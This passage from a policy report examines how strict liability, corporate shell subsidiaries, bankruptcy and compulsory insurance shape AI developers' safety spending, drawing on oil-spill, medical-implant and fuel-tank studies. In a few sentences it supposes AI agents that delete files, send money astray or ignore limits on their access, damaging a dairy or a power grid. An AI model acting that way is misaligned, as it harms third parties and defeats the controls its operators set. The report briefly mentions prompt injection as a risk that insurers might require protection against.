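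The 63 per cent excludes the effect of double hulls, which Homan and Steiner estimated separately. But it combines the effect of higher liability with the effects of better inspections, audits and everything else that changed in 1991, and the data cannot separate them. The shock of the Exxon Valdez spill might have made owners more careful even without a new law. A comparison with tankers in other countries' waters would have helped, but the study does not include one.

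Homan and Steiner also estimate that without the Act there would have been 26 of the larger spills in 2004, instead of the actual five. This figure is less reliable because it comes from extending a model of the years 1976 to 1990 fourteen years ahead. For all spills above 1,000 gallons, the same method predicts over 80 per cent more spills in 2004 than in 1990, although the number had generally been falling before the Act.

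The Congressional Research Service (2009) describes the Act's higher liability as a greater deterrent and also mentions its new requirements for preventing and preparing for spills. The two may well have reinforced each other, since an owner who would owe more for a spill has more reason to take an inspector's findings seriously.

*U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, published in Oil & Gas Journal the year after the Act, reported that tanker owners around the world were trying to shield themselves from the new liability, and that industry officials warned some of the owners' methods could make spills more likely. The officials had an interest in lower liability, and spills became rarer. Their warning is still plausible for other industries, and the next section discusses evidence from hazardous waste.

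### Does liability encourage or discourage new products?

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They estimated that average liability costs raised firms' research intensity (research spending relative to firm size) by 15 per cent, but that very high liability costs reduced innovation. The study compared different firms at one time, so the cause could run the other way. A company that invents many products may pay more for liability insurance because insurers don't yet know how risky the products are. The research also may not have been about safety.

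The clearest example of companies leaving a market comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and earned about five cents from each, or a few thousand dollars in all. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

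DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants, such as heart valves, fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. Patenting of the polymers used in implants did not fall significantly, since the suppliers had many other customers.

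Foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, reduced their patenting less, which suggests that the shortage of materials, rather than patients' fear of implants, was the main cause of the decline in patenting. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, before subtracting any harm those devices would have done. The study's main weakness for this report is that it examines a surge in lawsuits rather than a switch from fault to strict liability.

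Galasso and Luo write that suppliers could also withdraw in AI, because large suppliers sell a general-purpose input to many small firms that may go bankrupt. For example, a developer could refuse to let hospitals use its model. An AI developer would usually lose more by withdrawing than DuPont did, since it may earn large fees from hospitals and can raise its prices to cover the risk.

DuPont did not possess the implants, so the rule on sources of increased danger would not normally have made it liable, just as it would not normally make the developer of a downloaded model liable. But DuPont's experience shows that a supplier may leave the market even if it wins in court. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered over the following four to five years, although the study does not establish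 that the exemption was the cause.

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), covers lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves, following 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm faced mass litigation over a type of device, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. The drop among its competitors was about half as large. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. Applications recovered after it ended, and the firms did not cut back on other types of device.

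The devices that firms introduced during and after litigation seem to have been safer. They had fewer reported deaths and injuries, and these made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Firms also filed more safety-related patents during the litigation. However, Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so lower use could explain part of the improvement in the reports. Doctors may also have avoided using the devices on their sickest patients.

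Part of the delay may have been unrelated to making the devices safer. Lawyers advise firms to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because victims may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. That would be a weaker reason for delay under Article 1187 of the Ukrainian code, since the victim does not have to prove a defect.

Companies may also invest in safety without any change in liability. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents for controlling radiation and detecting malfunctions then more than doubled relative to patents for other features of such machines. Some of the inventions were simple alerts. Others revived a long-shelved imaging method that needed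 much less radiation but was slower and produced poorer images.

After 2010, hospitals carried out fewer high-radiation scans and were also more likely to make their CT scanners safer by replacing or upgrading them. Liability law had not changed, so the likely cause was that patients and hospitals had become more worried about radiation. This makes it harder to credit liability with safety improvements that follow a famous accident, such as the decline in oil spills after the Exxon Valdez.

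### Why the civil-code rule is hard to evaluate

A similar study of Article 1187 or Russia's Article 1079 would be difficult. The rule dates from 1922, when cars were rare, so neither country has had a period of mass motoring under the ordinary fault rule to compare with the present. American states introduced workers' compensation in different years, so researchers could compare states that had adopted it with states that had not, but each civil code applies to a whole country at once.

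The effect on drivers may also be too small to detect. Defendants already have to disprove fault under the ordinary rule, so strict liability makes a difference only when they could have disproved it. Compulsory insurance pays for much of the harm, and drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes regardless of liability.

A court decision that reclassifies one kind of object, such as the Ukrainian Supreme Court's scooter ruling of March 2023, would make a better test. A researcher could compare injuries per kilometre from scooters and bicycles before and after the decision. But few riders keep up with Supreme Court rulings, and the war has changed traffic across the country. Scooter rental companies would be better subjects than riders, because they employ lawyers and can change the speed limit on thousands of scooters at once.

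### How much of this applies to AI?

The American evidence is strongest where accidents were common. Fishback and Kantor report that manufacturing had roughly two deaths, ten permanent partial disabilities and 120 temporary disabling injuries per thousand workers each year. A factory owner with a thousand workers could therefore see within a year or two whether new machine guards were working. Insurers could see it too, and charged safer employers lower premiums.

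The gravest AI accidents would be much rarer, and some would be of kinds that have never happened before. In the last section's example, a developer that raised its safety spending from $50 million to $150 million a year cut its annual chance of a $20 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Over fourteen years, the length of Homan and Steiner's record after the Oil Pollution Act, the developer would have a 75 per cent chance of no accident at the lower spending and 87 per cent at the higher. The developer, its insurer and the courts could learn very little from an accident-free record about whether the extra $100 million had worked.

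Even in the oil industry, the largest accidents were too rare to show clearly whether safety had improved. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reports that there were no spills of more than a million gallons in US waters from 1991 to 1995, and that Coast Guard records going back to 1973 show no similar period without one. But it also notes that one or two such spills could have changed the statistics dramatically. The Exxon Valdez spill was more than a thousand times larger than Homan and Steiner's 10,000-gallon threshold for a larger spill, so a fall in the number of spills above that threshold is weak evidence about the next disaster of that size.

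Accidents also have to become public before anyone can sue. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let manufacturers report problems with about 100 types of medical device through a system closed to the public. In a study of device manufacturers, Galasso and Luo found that publicly reported problems made litigation more likely, while hidden ones did not. If AI developers can keep their incidents private, liability will give them less reason to prevent those incidents.

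However, liability may do more to prevent AI catastrophes than it did to prevent ordinary product accidents. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that market forces already push companies to prevent product accidents and small harms, but do too little to make them prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders.

Some AI accidents are common. Agents can delete the wrong files, send money to the wrong account or enter systems without permission, and a developer whose model runs millions of tasks a day may see many such failures in a month. Developers can also run the same task thousands of times in a test environment, while a tanker owner could not do this with a ship. For these smaller accidents, a liable developer could learn which precautions work about as quickly as a factory owner did, and an insurer with access to the records could set prices accordingly.

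Small incidents are a better guide to the risk of large ones when both have the same causes. For example, an AI agent that ignores the limits on its access might spoil one dairy's milk or shut down a regional power grid, and training it to respect those limits would reduce both risks. But records of accidental file deletions would help little in estimating the chance that someone uses a model to help design a biological weapon.

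Even with plenty of data, it is hard to tell whether companies are spending enough on safety. *Product and Occupational Liability*, a 1991 economics article, concluded that liability costs clearly affected workplace and product safety, but that nobody had a precise estimate of how far safety was from the best level, or even knew whether there was too little or too much of it.

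## Can a developer escape by using shell companies or going bankrupt?

A court can order a developer to pay $20 billion, but victims cannot collect more than the developer owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to them. For example, someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $30,000 or $100,000.

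### How limited assets reduce safety spending

In the earlier example, a strictly liable developer's agents could cause a $20 billion accident. If the developer has only $6 billion, an accident costs it $6 billion and the victims bear the other $14 billion. The table shows what developers with different assets expect to pay for safety and accidents together, in millions of dollars a year.

| Safety investment | Chance of an accident | Total cost with $20 billion in assets | Total cost with $6 billion | Total cost with $2 billion |
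|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 800 | 240 | 80 |
| 50 | 2% | 450 | 170 | 90 |
| 150 | 1% | 350 | 210 | 170 |
| 400 | 0.8% | 560 | 448 | 416 |

Each developer chooses the option with the lowest total cost. The one with $20 billion spends $150 million on safety, the one with $6 billion spends $50 million, and the one with $2 billion spends nothing.

Under fault liability with a correct standard of $150 million, the $6 billion developer would spend the full $150 million, for the same reason as when victims could recover only $6 billion of their losses. The extra $100 million would remove its whole expected bill of $120 million a year, whereas under strict liability it would only halve the chance of losing $6 billion, saving $60 million a year.

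The developer with $2 billion also ignores the fault standard, because doing nothing costs it only $80 million. With these figures, fault liability produces more safety spending than strict liability if the developer has between $5 billion and $10 billion, and the two rules have the same effect outside that range.

Some economists dispute that insolvency weakens strict liability more than negligence. Shavell's model treats care as effort, but if care costs money, an insolvent company pays for it partly with money that its victims would otherwise have taken. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also dispute the usual ranking. But this discount on care is tiny when accidents are rare. A developer that spends $150 million on safety and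 has a 1 per cent chance of bankruptcy gets an expected discount of only $1.5 million. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, add that sensible owners would pay out spare money as dividends rather than leave it in the company for victims to take.

Limited assets also keep dangerous services open. In the earlier example the agents earned $250 million a year, so a developer that could pay for all the harm they caused would lose $100 million and close the service. The $2 billion developer makes a profit of $170 million, even though its agents cause $800 million of expected harm. It has to add only $8 to each of its ten million subscriptions to cover its costs, while a careful and solvent rival has to add $35, so competition favours the developer that cannot pay for all the harm.

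### Moving the risk into a subsidiary

A rich developer can get the same advantage by moving its agents into a poor company. Suppose a company with $30 billion owns a model. It sets up a subsidiary with $2 billion, licenses the model to it, and lets the subsidiary's own staff run the agents on rented computers. Shareholders, including parent companies, normally risk only what they have invested. The group's expected cost falls from $350 million to $80 million a year, because it stops spending on safety and no longer has to pay most of the damages.

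The subsidiary could be much poorer than this. A Russian limited liability company needs share capital of only 10,000 roubles, and Ukrainian law sets no minimum.

The rule on sources of increased danger makes it easier for a parent company to escape liability through a subsidiary, because the rule holds the possessor liable rather than the owner. The owner of a lorry stops being its possessor when a lessee takes it and supplies the driver. Similarly, the parent could keep ownership of a model worth billions while the subsidiary became the possessor of the running system. If the owner were liable instead, the parent would have to give up the model to escape liability.

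### When would the parent still have to pay?

The victim's simplest argument is that the subsidiary never had actual control. If the parent's engineers still start, update and stop the agents, the parent is probably the possessor, regardless of how the licence describes it. Russia's Supreme Court likewise did not treat the documents as decisive in the case of the hired loader. To transfer the risk, the parent would have to let the subsidiary run its own copy of the model, and a developer may not want to give up that much control.

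If the subsidiary really is the possessor, the victim has to use company law to make the parent pay. American courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", making a shareholder pay the company's debts. Ukrainian and Russian law have no general rule of that name, though courts in both countries can refuse to protect someone who abuses a right. Article 67.3 of the Russian code makes a parent jointly liable for transactions its subsidiary enters into on the parent's instructions. An accident is not a transaction, so this rule helps lenders more than accident victims.

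Insolvency law is more useful. Russia's insolvency statute defines a controlling person as anyone who could give the company binding instructions or otherwise determine what it did, normally in the three years before it became insolvent. If that person's conduct made it impossible to pay the creditors in full, they must pay the rest under Article 61.11. Supreme Court guidance from December 2017 covers business groups that direct income to some companies and leave most of the debt with another. A group whose subsidiary earned $250 million a year and paid $240 million of it to its parent in licence fees would fit that description well.

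Similarly, under Article 61 of Ukraine's Code of Bankruptcy Procedures, founders, managers and others who can give a company binding instructions may have to cover its unpaid debts if the bankruptcy was their fault.

In both countries, therefore, the subsidiary is strictly liable for the accident, but the parent's liability depends on fault, and it can defend itself by showing that it behaved properly. Under the Russian statute, a controlling person is not liable if they prove that they acted reasonably and in good faith in the company's interests. A parent that drained its subsidiary's bank account would probably lose, but one that charged a fair licence fee could argue that the accident, not its own conduct, caused the bankruptcy. The victims would then have to persuade the court that giving the subsidiary so little money was itself wrongful.

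### What companies did in hazardous industries

In 1973 Allied Chemical contracted out its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied was to supply the raw materials and buy the finished pesticide. Kepone dust soon covered the factory floor, and emissions from the plant sometimes stopped the traffic outside. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the company was worth $32 by then and never paid the fine.

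Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for a similar pattern across the American economy by studying small firms that entered the market between 1967 and 1980, when workers gained stronger claims over exposure to dangerous substances. After the law changed, many small firms entered the industries with the highest potential liability. Such firms can avoid paying compensation if a worker develops cancer decades after exposure, when the firm no longer exists. The pattern is consistent with large companies handing over their most dangerous work to them, but data on new firms can't show why people founded them.

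Tanker owners divided their fleets among single-ship companies. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that such companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991, the year after the Oil Pollution Act, though some of the increase may have come before the Act. A Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage, and so bear the liability risk, for at least ten cents a barrel. Spills still became rarer after the Act, as the last section described, so any harm from these tactics did not outweigh the improvements.

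Alberini and Austin tested strict liability more directly by comparing the number of people injured in chemical spills in each American state. States have their own laws on cleaning up toxic sites. In 1987, 27 states imposed strict liability under these laws, and by 1995, 40 did. The rest relied on negligence.

The estimated effect of strict liability on injuries changes direction with the statistical method, so it deserves some caution. States that used strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states, and allowing for permanent differences between states reduced the gap to about 40 per cent. But states with many spills were also more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin modelled that choice, strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries. A separate estimate, which used only the states with strict liability, was roughly 10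 per cent fewer injuries after five years.

Small factories seem to have responded differently to strict liability than large ones. In states with strict liability, a 1 per cent increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24 per cent more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear relationship with injuries. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of larger plants. We would expect this pattern if strict liability made large companies more careful, or led them to pass dangerous work to small ones. In the published version of the study, Alberini and Austin (2002) found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so existing small firms may have taken on riskier work.

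*The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) provides the clearest evidence on parent companies. Akey and Appel studied the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision about who pays to clean up toxic sites. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. The Supreme Court rejected that approach. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, a parent is now liable only if there are grounds for piercing the corporate veil or if it managed the polluting operations itself.

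The decision changed little in parts of the country where the courts had already used a narrow test. Akey and Appel therefore compared subsidiaries' plants there with plants in places where the decision gave parents new protection. They also compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the following five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5 to 9 per cent more toxic pollution into the ground.

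The plants did not produce noticeably more or employ more people, but they cut back on prevention. Changes to the production process that reduce pollution, such as modified equipment, fell by 15 to 17 per cent, while cheaper measures such as better record keeping did not change. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts. This fits the theory, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary runs out of money.

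This is good evidence that parent liability affects spending on safety. It also matters for how a Ukrainian or Russian court should define control. A test of who actually ran the system resembles the *Bestfoods* rule, under which pollution rose. A test of who could have controlled it resembles the broader rule that the Supreme Court rejected.

Research on corporate structure supports the same conclusion but is less conclusive. Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi (2023), in *Managing risk in corporate groups*, argue that business groups put more of their units into separate companies in countries where courts seldom hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of companies in a group was associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions.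 That may be partly because large groups in dirty industries tend to have more layers.

### Would an AI developer do the same?

The largest technology companies could pay for the accident in the example. Trout noted in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but thought that a sudden $20 billion claim could bankrupt many AI start-ups. The finances of these start-ups change quickly. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year, but it was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Fortune also reported that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If a company with commitments like these failed, its suppliers would compete with accident victims for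 its remaining assets.

A developer would struggle to train a leading model inside a shell company. Training takes billions of dollars of computing power and scarce staff, and the finished model is a valuable asset that victims could claim. A company with a lot to lose would therefore usually be responsible for accidents during training and testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Running a finished model is easier to move into a separate subsidiary, because the subsidiary needs only a licence, some staff and rented computers. The cloud company may insist that the parent guarantee the bill, but the parent can do that without guaranteeing compensation for accidents. Potential victims, such as the dairy next door, never get a chance to ask for a guarantee. The need for capital is therefore less of an obstacle to shell companies than it first appears.

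A developer's brand may protect victims better. Business customers want a contract with a company they know, and a famous developer that left victims unpaid would probably lose many of these customers. Escaping liability may also save too little to be worth the trouble. The $270 million a year in the example is about a day and a half of Anthropic's recent revenue. A struggling, little-known developer would have more to gain.

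Akey and Appel's results support that distinction. Pollution rose mainly among groups that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, and it rose more where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. Many AI start-ups lose money and pay their staff partly in shares, so they may respond more like these groups than like an established company.

Often the developer doesn't need to create a shell company, because the customer who runs the model already has too little money to compensate victims. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) points out that a small company can offer automated legal advice to thousands of people while owning too little to pay for a systematic error. If a small company ran agents on a downloaded model, it would be their possessor, so the developer would owe nothing under the rule on sources of increased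 danger. Veil piercing would not help the victims either, since the developer does not own the company. Allied Chemical's arrangement with Life Sciences worked in much the same way.

Even the richest developer is judgment-proof for the worst accidents, meaning it could not pay the full damages. Suppose a developer with $200 billion could spend $500 million a year to cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The measure would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year. But it would save the developer only $200 million a year, because the developer cannot lose more than the $200 billion it has, so liability alone would not give it enough reason to pay for the measure.

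Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem. Trout does not think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and considers the race for market share more important. Trout also notes that the standard model includes only a company's present assets, not the future profits it would lose in a bankruptcy. These points are reasonable for companies that expect enormous profits, but less persuasive for a company that is already failing.

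### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, which ran chatbots that people used as companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, and families had sued it over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would keep running.

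The sale shows how little may be left for people with claims. The bid was about 3 per cent of the earlier valuation, and victims usually have to share such money with other creditors. In an American bankruptcy sale, the buyer can often take over the business without its old debts, so a service can continue after the company that owed compensation has gone.

The bankruptcy does not show that anyone planned to escape liability, since start-ups often fail for ordinary commercial reasons. The investors who had bought shares at the billion-dollar valuation made a profit when they were bought out in August 2024, under a licensing deal with Google, at a reported valuation of about $2.5 billion. Such a deal can also have ordinary commercial reasons. Internal documents would be stronger evidence of intent if they showed that the owners took money out because they expected claims, or that managers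 skipped precautions because they expected bankruptcy to cover the cost.

### Minimum assets

The law could bar a company from running dangerous AI unless it has enough money to pay for accidents. In the example, a minimum of a little over $10 billion would be enough to make a strictly liable developer spend $150 million on safety.

Shavell mainly objects that such a rule also excludes companies that ought to operate. Suppose a developer has $6 billion and its agents are worth $600 million a year to customers. With proper precautions, safety and expected harm together cost $350 million a year, so the service is worth having. The developer could afford this every year, but the rule would shut it down because it could not pay $20 billion at once. Universities and small companies would suffer most, and the largest developers would face less competition.

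The minimum would also have to apply continuously. Otherwise the owners could put $10 billion into the company to get permission and then take it out as a dividend. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) compares asset requirements with compulsory insurance, which lets a company pay for the risk in yearly premiums. The next section discusses that alternative.

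### Liability for parents, lenders and investors

If the $30 billion parent were liable for its shell company's accidents, the group would gain nothing by moving the agents there and would go back to spending $150 million on safety. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki proposes an American statute that would make whoever controlled a company at the time of a wrongful act liable for it. Under a similar rule for AI, victims would not have to argue that the parent had behaved improperly.

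If a parent company is liable only when it actually directs its subsidiary's work, it has a reason to keep its best safety engineers away from the subsidiary, because their help could count as control. Liability based on the power to control would remove that reason, since the parent would be liable whether or not it helped. Neither rule would cover a developer that licenses its model to an independent company, so some developers might replace their subsidiaries with outside customers.

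Lenders and large investors could also be made liable for what remains once the company's own money runs out. Shavell's condition for extending liability to them is that they have assets at stake and can influence the company's behaviour. Suppose a bank lends to the $6 billion developer and would have to pay the remaining $14 billion after an accident. Raising safety spending from $50 million to $150 million would save the bank $140 million a year in expected payments and the developer $60 million. Together they would save $200 million by spending an extra $100 million, so the bank would make the extra spending a condition of the loan.

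However, a bank may know little about AI safety, and it might refuse to lend at all if it could be held liable. Small shareholders have even less influence, and making them liable would mostly discourage investment. Extending liability works best for a large investor with a board seat, or for a cloud company that both owns shares in a developer and supplies its computing power. The cloud company can afford to pay damages, has the technical staff to check the developer's work, and can threaten to withhold the computing power.

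## Does insurance make developers safer or only pay for the harm?

A developer that could not pay $20 billion in damages after an accident may still be able to afford the yearly premium for insurance that covers them. Insurance makes victims more likely to be compensated, but it can also weaken the developer's reason to prevent accidents, because the insurer now bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Its strength depends largely on how the insurer sets the premium.

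### What the premium rewards

Suppose the developer from the earlier examples buys a policy that pays the whole $20 billion. Its yearly costs are then its safety spending plus the premium. The table shows this total in millions of dollars for three kinds of premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit.

| Safety investment | Expected harm | Total if the premium equals expected harm | Total if the premium is always 800 | Total if the insurer can check only the first 50 of safety spending |
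|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 50 | 400 | 450 | 850 | 450 |
| 150 | 200 | 350 | 950 | 550 |
| 400 | 160 | 560 | 1,200 | 800 |

If the premium equals the expected harm, the developer spends $150 million on safety, as it would without insurance, and the yearly chance of an accident is 1 per cent. If the premium is flat, the developer spends nothing, because no precaution lowers the premium, and the chance is 4 per cent. If the insurer can check only the first $50 million of safety work, the developer spends only that much, and the chance is 2 per cent. The victims receive full compensation in all three cases.

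Moral hazard raises the flat premium to $800 million. If an insurer started by charging $200 million, expecting its customers to be careful, the customers would stop spending on safety and the insurer would have to raise the price to cover the extra accidents.

Accurately priced insurance does not improve the incentives of a developer that could have paid for the accident on its own. It matters more for firms with few assets. If the law made the developer with $2 billion in assets buy full cover at an accurate price, the developer would spend $150 million on safety instead of nothing. It would not buy the policy voluntarily, because doing so would raise its yearly costs from $80 million to $350 million.

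### How insurers limit moral hazard

To charge a risk-based premium, an insurer must assess each customer's risk. It could, for example, inspect a developer's test results and find out who has the authority to stop a release. But it would struggle to see how persistently engineers follow up odd results, so the premium would not reward that care.

A deductible leaves the insured developer to pay part of each loss. In the last column of the table, the developer skips another $100 million of safety work that would cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The deductible would have to exceed $10 billion to make the work worth paying for. Few developers could pay that much, and those that could need insurance less. Deductibles therefore do more to prevent small, common accidents than catastrophes.

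An insurer can also refuse cover unless the customer takes a particular precaution. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The insurer doesn't need to know exactly how much the precaution reduces the risk, but it must check that the customer keeps using it.

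Monitoring can help insurance make the insured safer. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurers monitor their driving for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30 per cent safer still. An AI developer that already keeps records of what its agents do could give an insurer similar information.

A developer keeps its reason to prevent losses that its insurance policy excludes if it has enough money to pay for them. If it does not, the exclusion leaves victims uncompensated and does little for safety.

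### Compulsory insurance in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia already require insurance for the most common source of increased danger, the car. Ukraine's new motor insurance law took effect in January 2025 with limits of 500,000 hryvnias per victim for injury or death and 250,000 for property damage. The Russian limits in 2025 were 500,000 roubles for injury or death and 400,000 for property damage. Some losses far exceed these limits. In a case RAPSI reported in August 2026, the insurer's 400,000 roubles covered only about a fifth of the owner's loss on a wrecked car.

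The possessor owes any damages above the insurance limit, so even an insured driver has some financial reason to avoid a serious crash. This works like a deductible, except that the driver pays the last part of the loss instead of the first. As with a deductible, a driver with no savings has little to lose.

Russian motor premiums partly reflect risk. Insurers multiply a base rate by factors for the region, the car's engine power, the drivers' age and experience, and their accident record. Since 2022 the factor for the accident record has ranged from 0.46 to 3.92, so a driver with the worst record pays about eight and a half times as much as one with the best, other things being equal. Ukraine's new law lets insurers set their own prices. A premium based on past crashes rewards care only later, once it shows in the driver's record. It would not have encouraged the driver in the first section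 to replace her brake line early, because she could not show the insurer that she had become safer.

Compulsory policies also handle bad behaviour differently from ordinary policies. In both countries, a motor insurer can pay the victim of a drunk driver and then recover the money from the driver. If the insurer could refuse to pay, an injured pedestrian would suffer for the driver's conduct.

Russia's law No. 225-FZ of 27 July 2010 requires possessors of dangerous facilities, such as chemical plants, mines, dams and petrol stations, to carry insurance. For industrial sites that must file a safety declaration, the minimum cover rises with the number of people an accident could harm, from 10 million roubles to 6.5 billion (about $81 million at 80 roubles to the dollar) for more than 3,000 people.

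The law also limits how much the insurer pays each victim. The family of a person killed gets 2 million roubles, and a company gets at most 500,000 for damage to its property. If the same limits applied to AI, the dairy that lost milk worth 1.6 million roubles would recover less than a third of its loss from the insurer.

Premiums under the 2010 law depend on the type of facility and the harm an accident could do. They also depend on whether earlier accidents happened because the possessor broke operating rules. Insurers may give a limited discount for a safer site. Plant managers therefore have some reason to invest in safety before an accident, while motor premiums give drivers only a weak one. Neither the motor laws nor the law on dangerous facilities requires an AI developer to insure a model as such.

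### Motor insurance in the United States

American states made motor insurance compulsory at different times, so economists can compare them. Twenty-two states required it in 1975, and 45 did by 1997. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998.

Because states with many uninsured drivers differ in other ways from states with few, Cohen and Dehejia looked at changes in the number of uninsured drivers that came from the new compulsory insurance laws. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each percentage-point drop in that share led to about 2 per cent more road deaths, which suggests that newly insured drivers took less care.

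If that estimate is right, deaths should have risen clearly when a state made insurance compulsory, but they did not. The estimated direct effect of the laws changed sign between versions of the analysis, and in the main version it could have been due to chance. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. That is possible, but the uncertain direct effect is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 2 per cent figure.

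They also studied "no-fault" motor insurance, which despite its name is almost the opposite of strict liability. Drivers claim for their injuries from their own insurers, and the law restricts lawsuits against the driver who caused the crash. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that these restrictions increased road deaths by about 6 per cent, or 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. The effect was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when they used only the four years around each change in the law. Their published version (2004) also reports that both insurance and reduced liability led to more deaths.

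However, several earlier studies of no-fault laws found no significant effect, and one found fewer deaths. Trout cites a 2010 review by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which found no conclusive evidence that accident rates were higher in no-fault states. The evidence from motor insurance is therefore mixed, but it gives some support to the concern about moral hazard.

It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger for AI developers. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful even when insured, because they may die in a crash, while the managers of an AI company usually face no physical danger from their product. But an insurer with five AI developers as customers could send engineers to all of them, whereas a motor insurer has millions of customers and cannot study each one closely.

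### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

The best evidence that insurers can improve safety comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required American owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide this cover. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank a year, whether the tank was new or rusting, and fuel taxes paid most of the remaining cost.

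Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states over 14 years. After the change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent in Michigan relative to the other two states. That amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided in eight years, which saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

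Private premiums gave owners a reason to replace their tanks. One large insurer's prices in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved more than $5,300 in premiums, in present value, and cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one. A past leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 per cent. Some insurers refused to cover the oldest steel tanks.

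Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because the fine for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day and anyone who bought the site would normally test the soil. Michigan also had slightly older tanks than its neighbours and expected more leaks, so it seems unlikely that the state changed its system because its tanks were already getting safer.

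This is strong evidence for risk-based premiums over a flat fee, which is the advantage that the premium equal to expected harm has over the flat premium in our table. It doesn't show that a rich company takes more care with insurance than without it, because the comparison didn't include having no insurance.

The case for insurance is stronger for small companies, because they pay premiums before a leak happens but can escape a fine afterwards by going bankrupt. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that fines do not work well for this reason, and that firms ignore direct orders to manage the risk properly.

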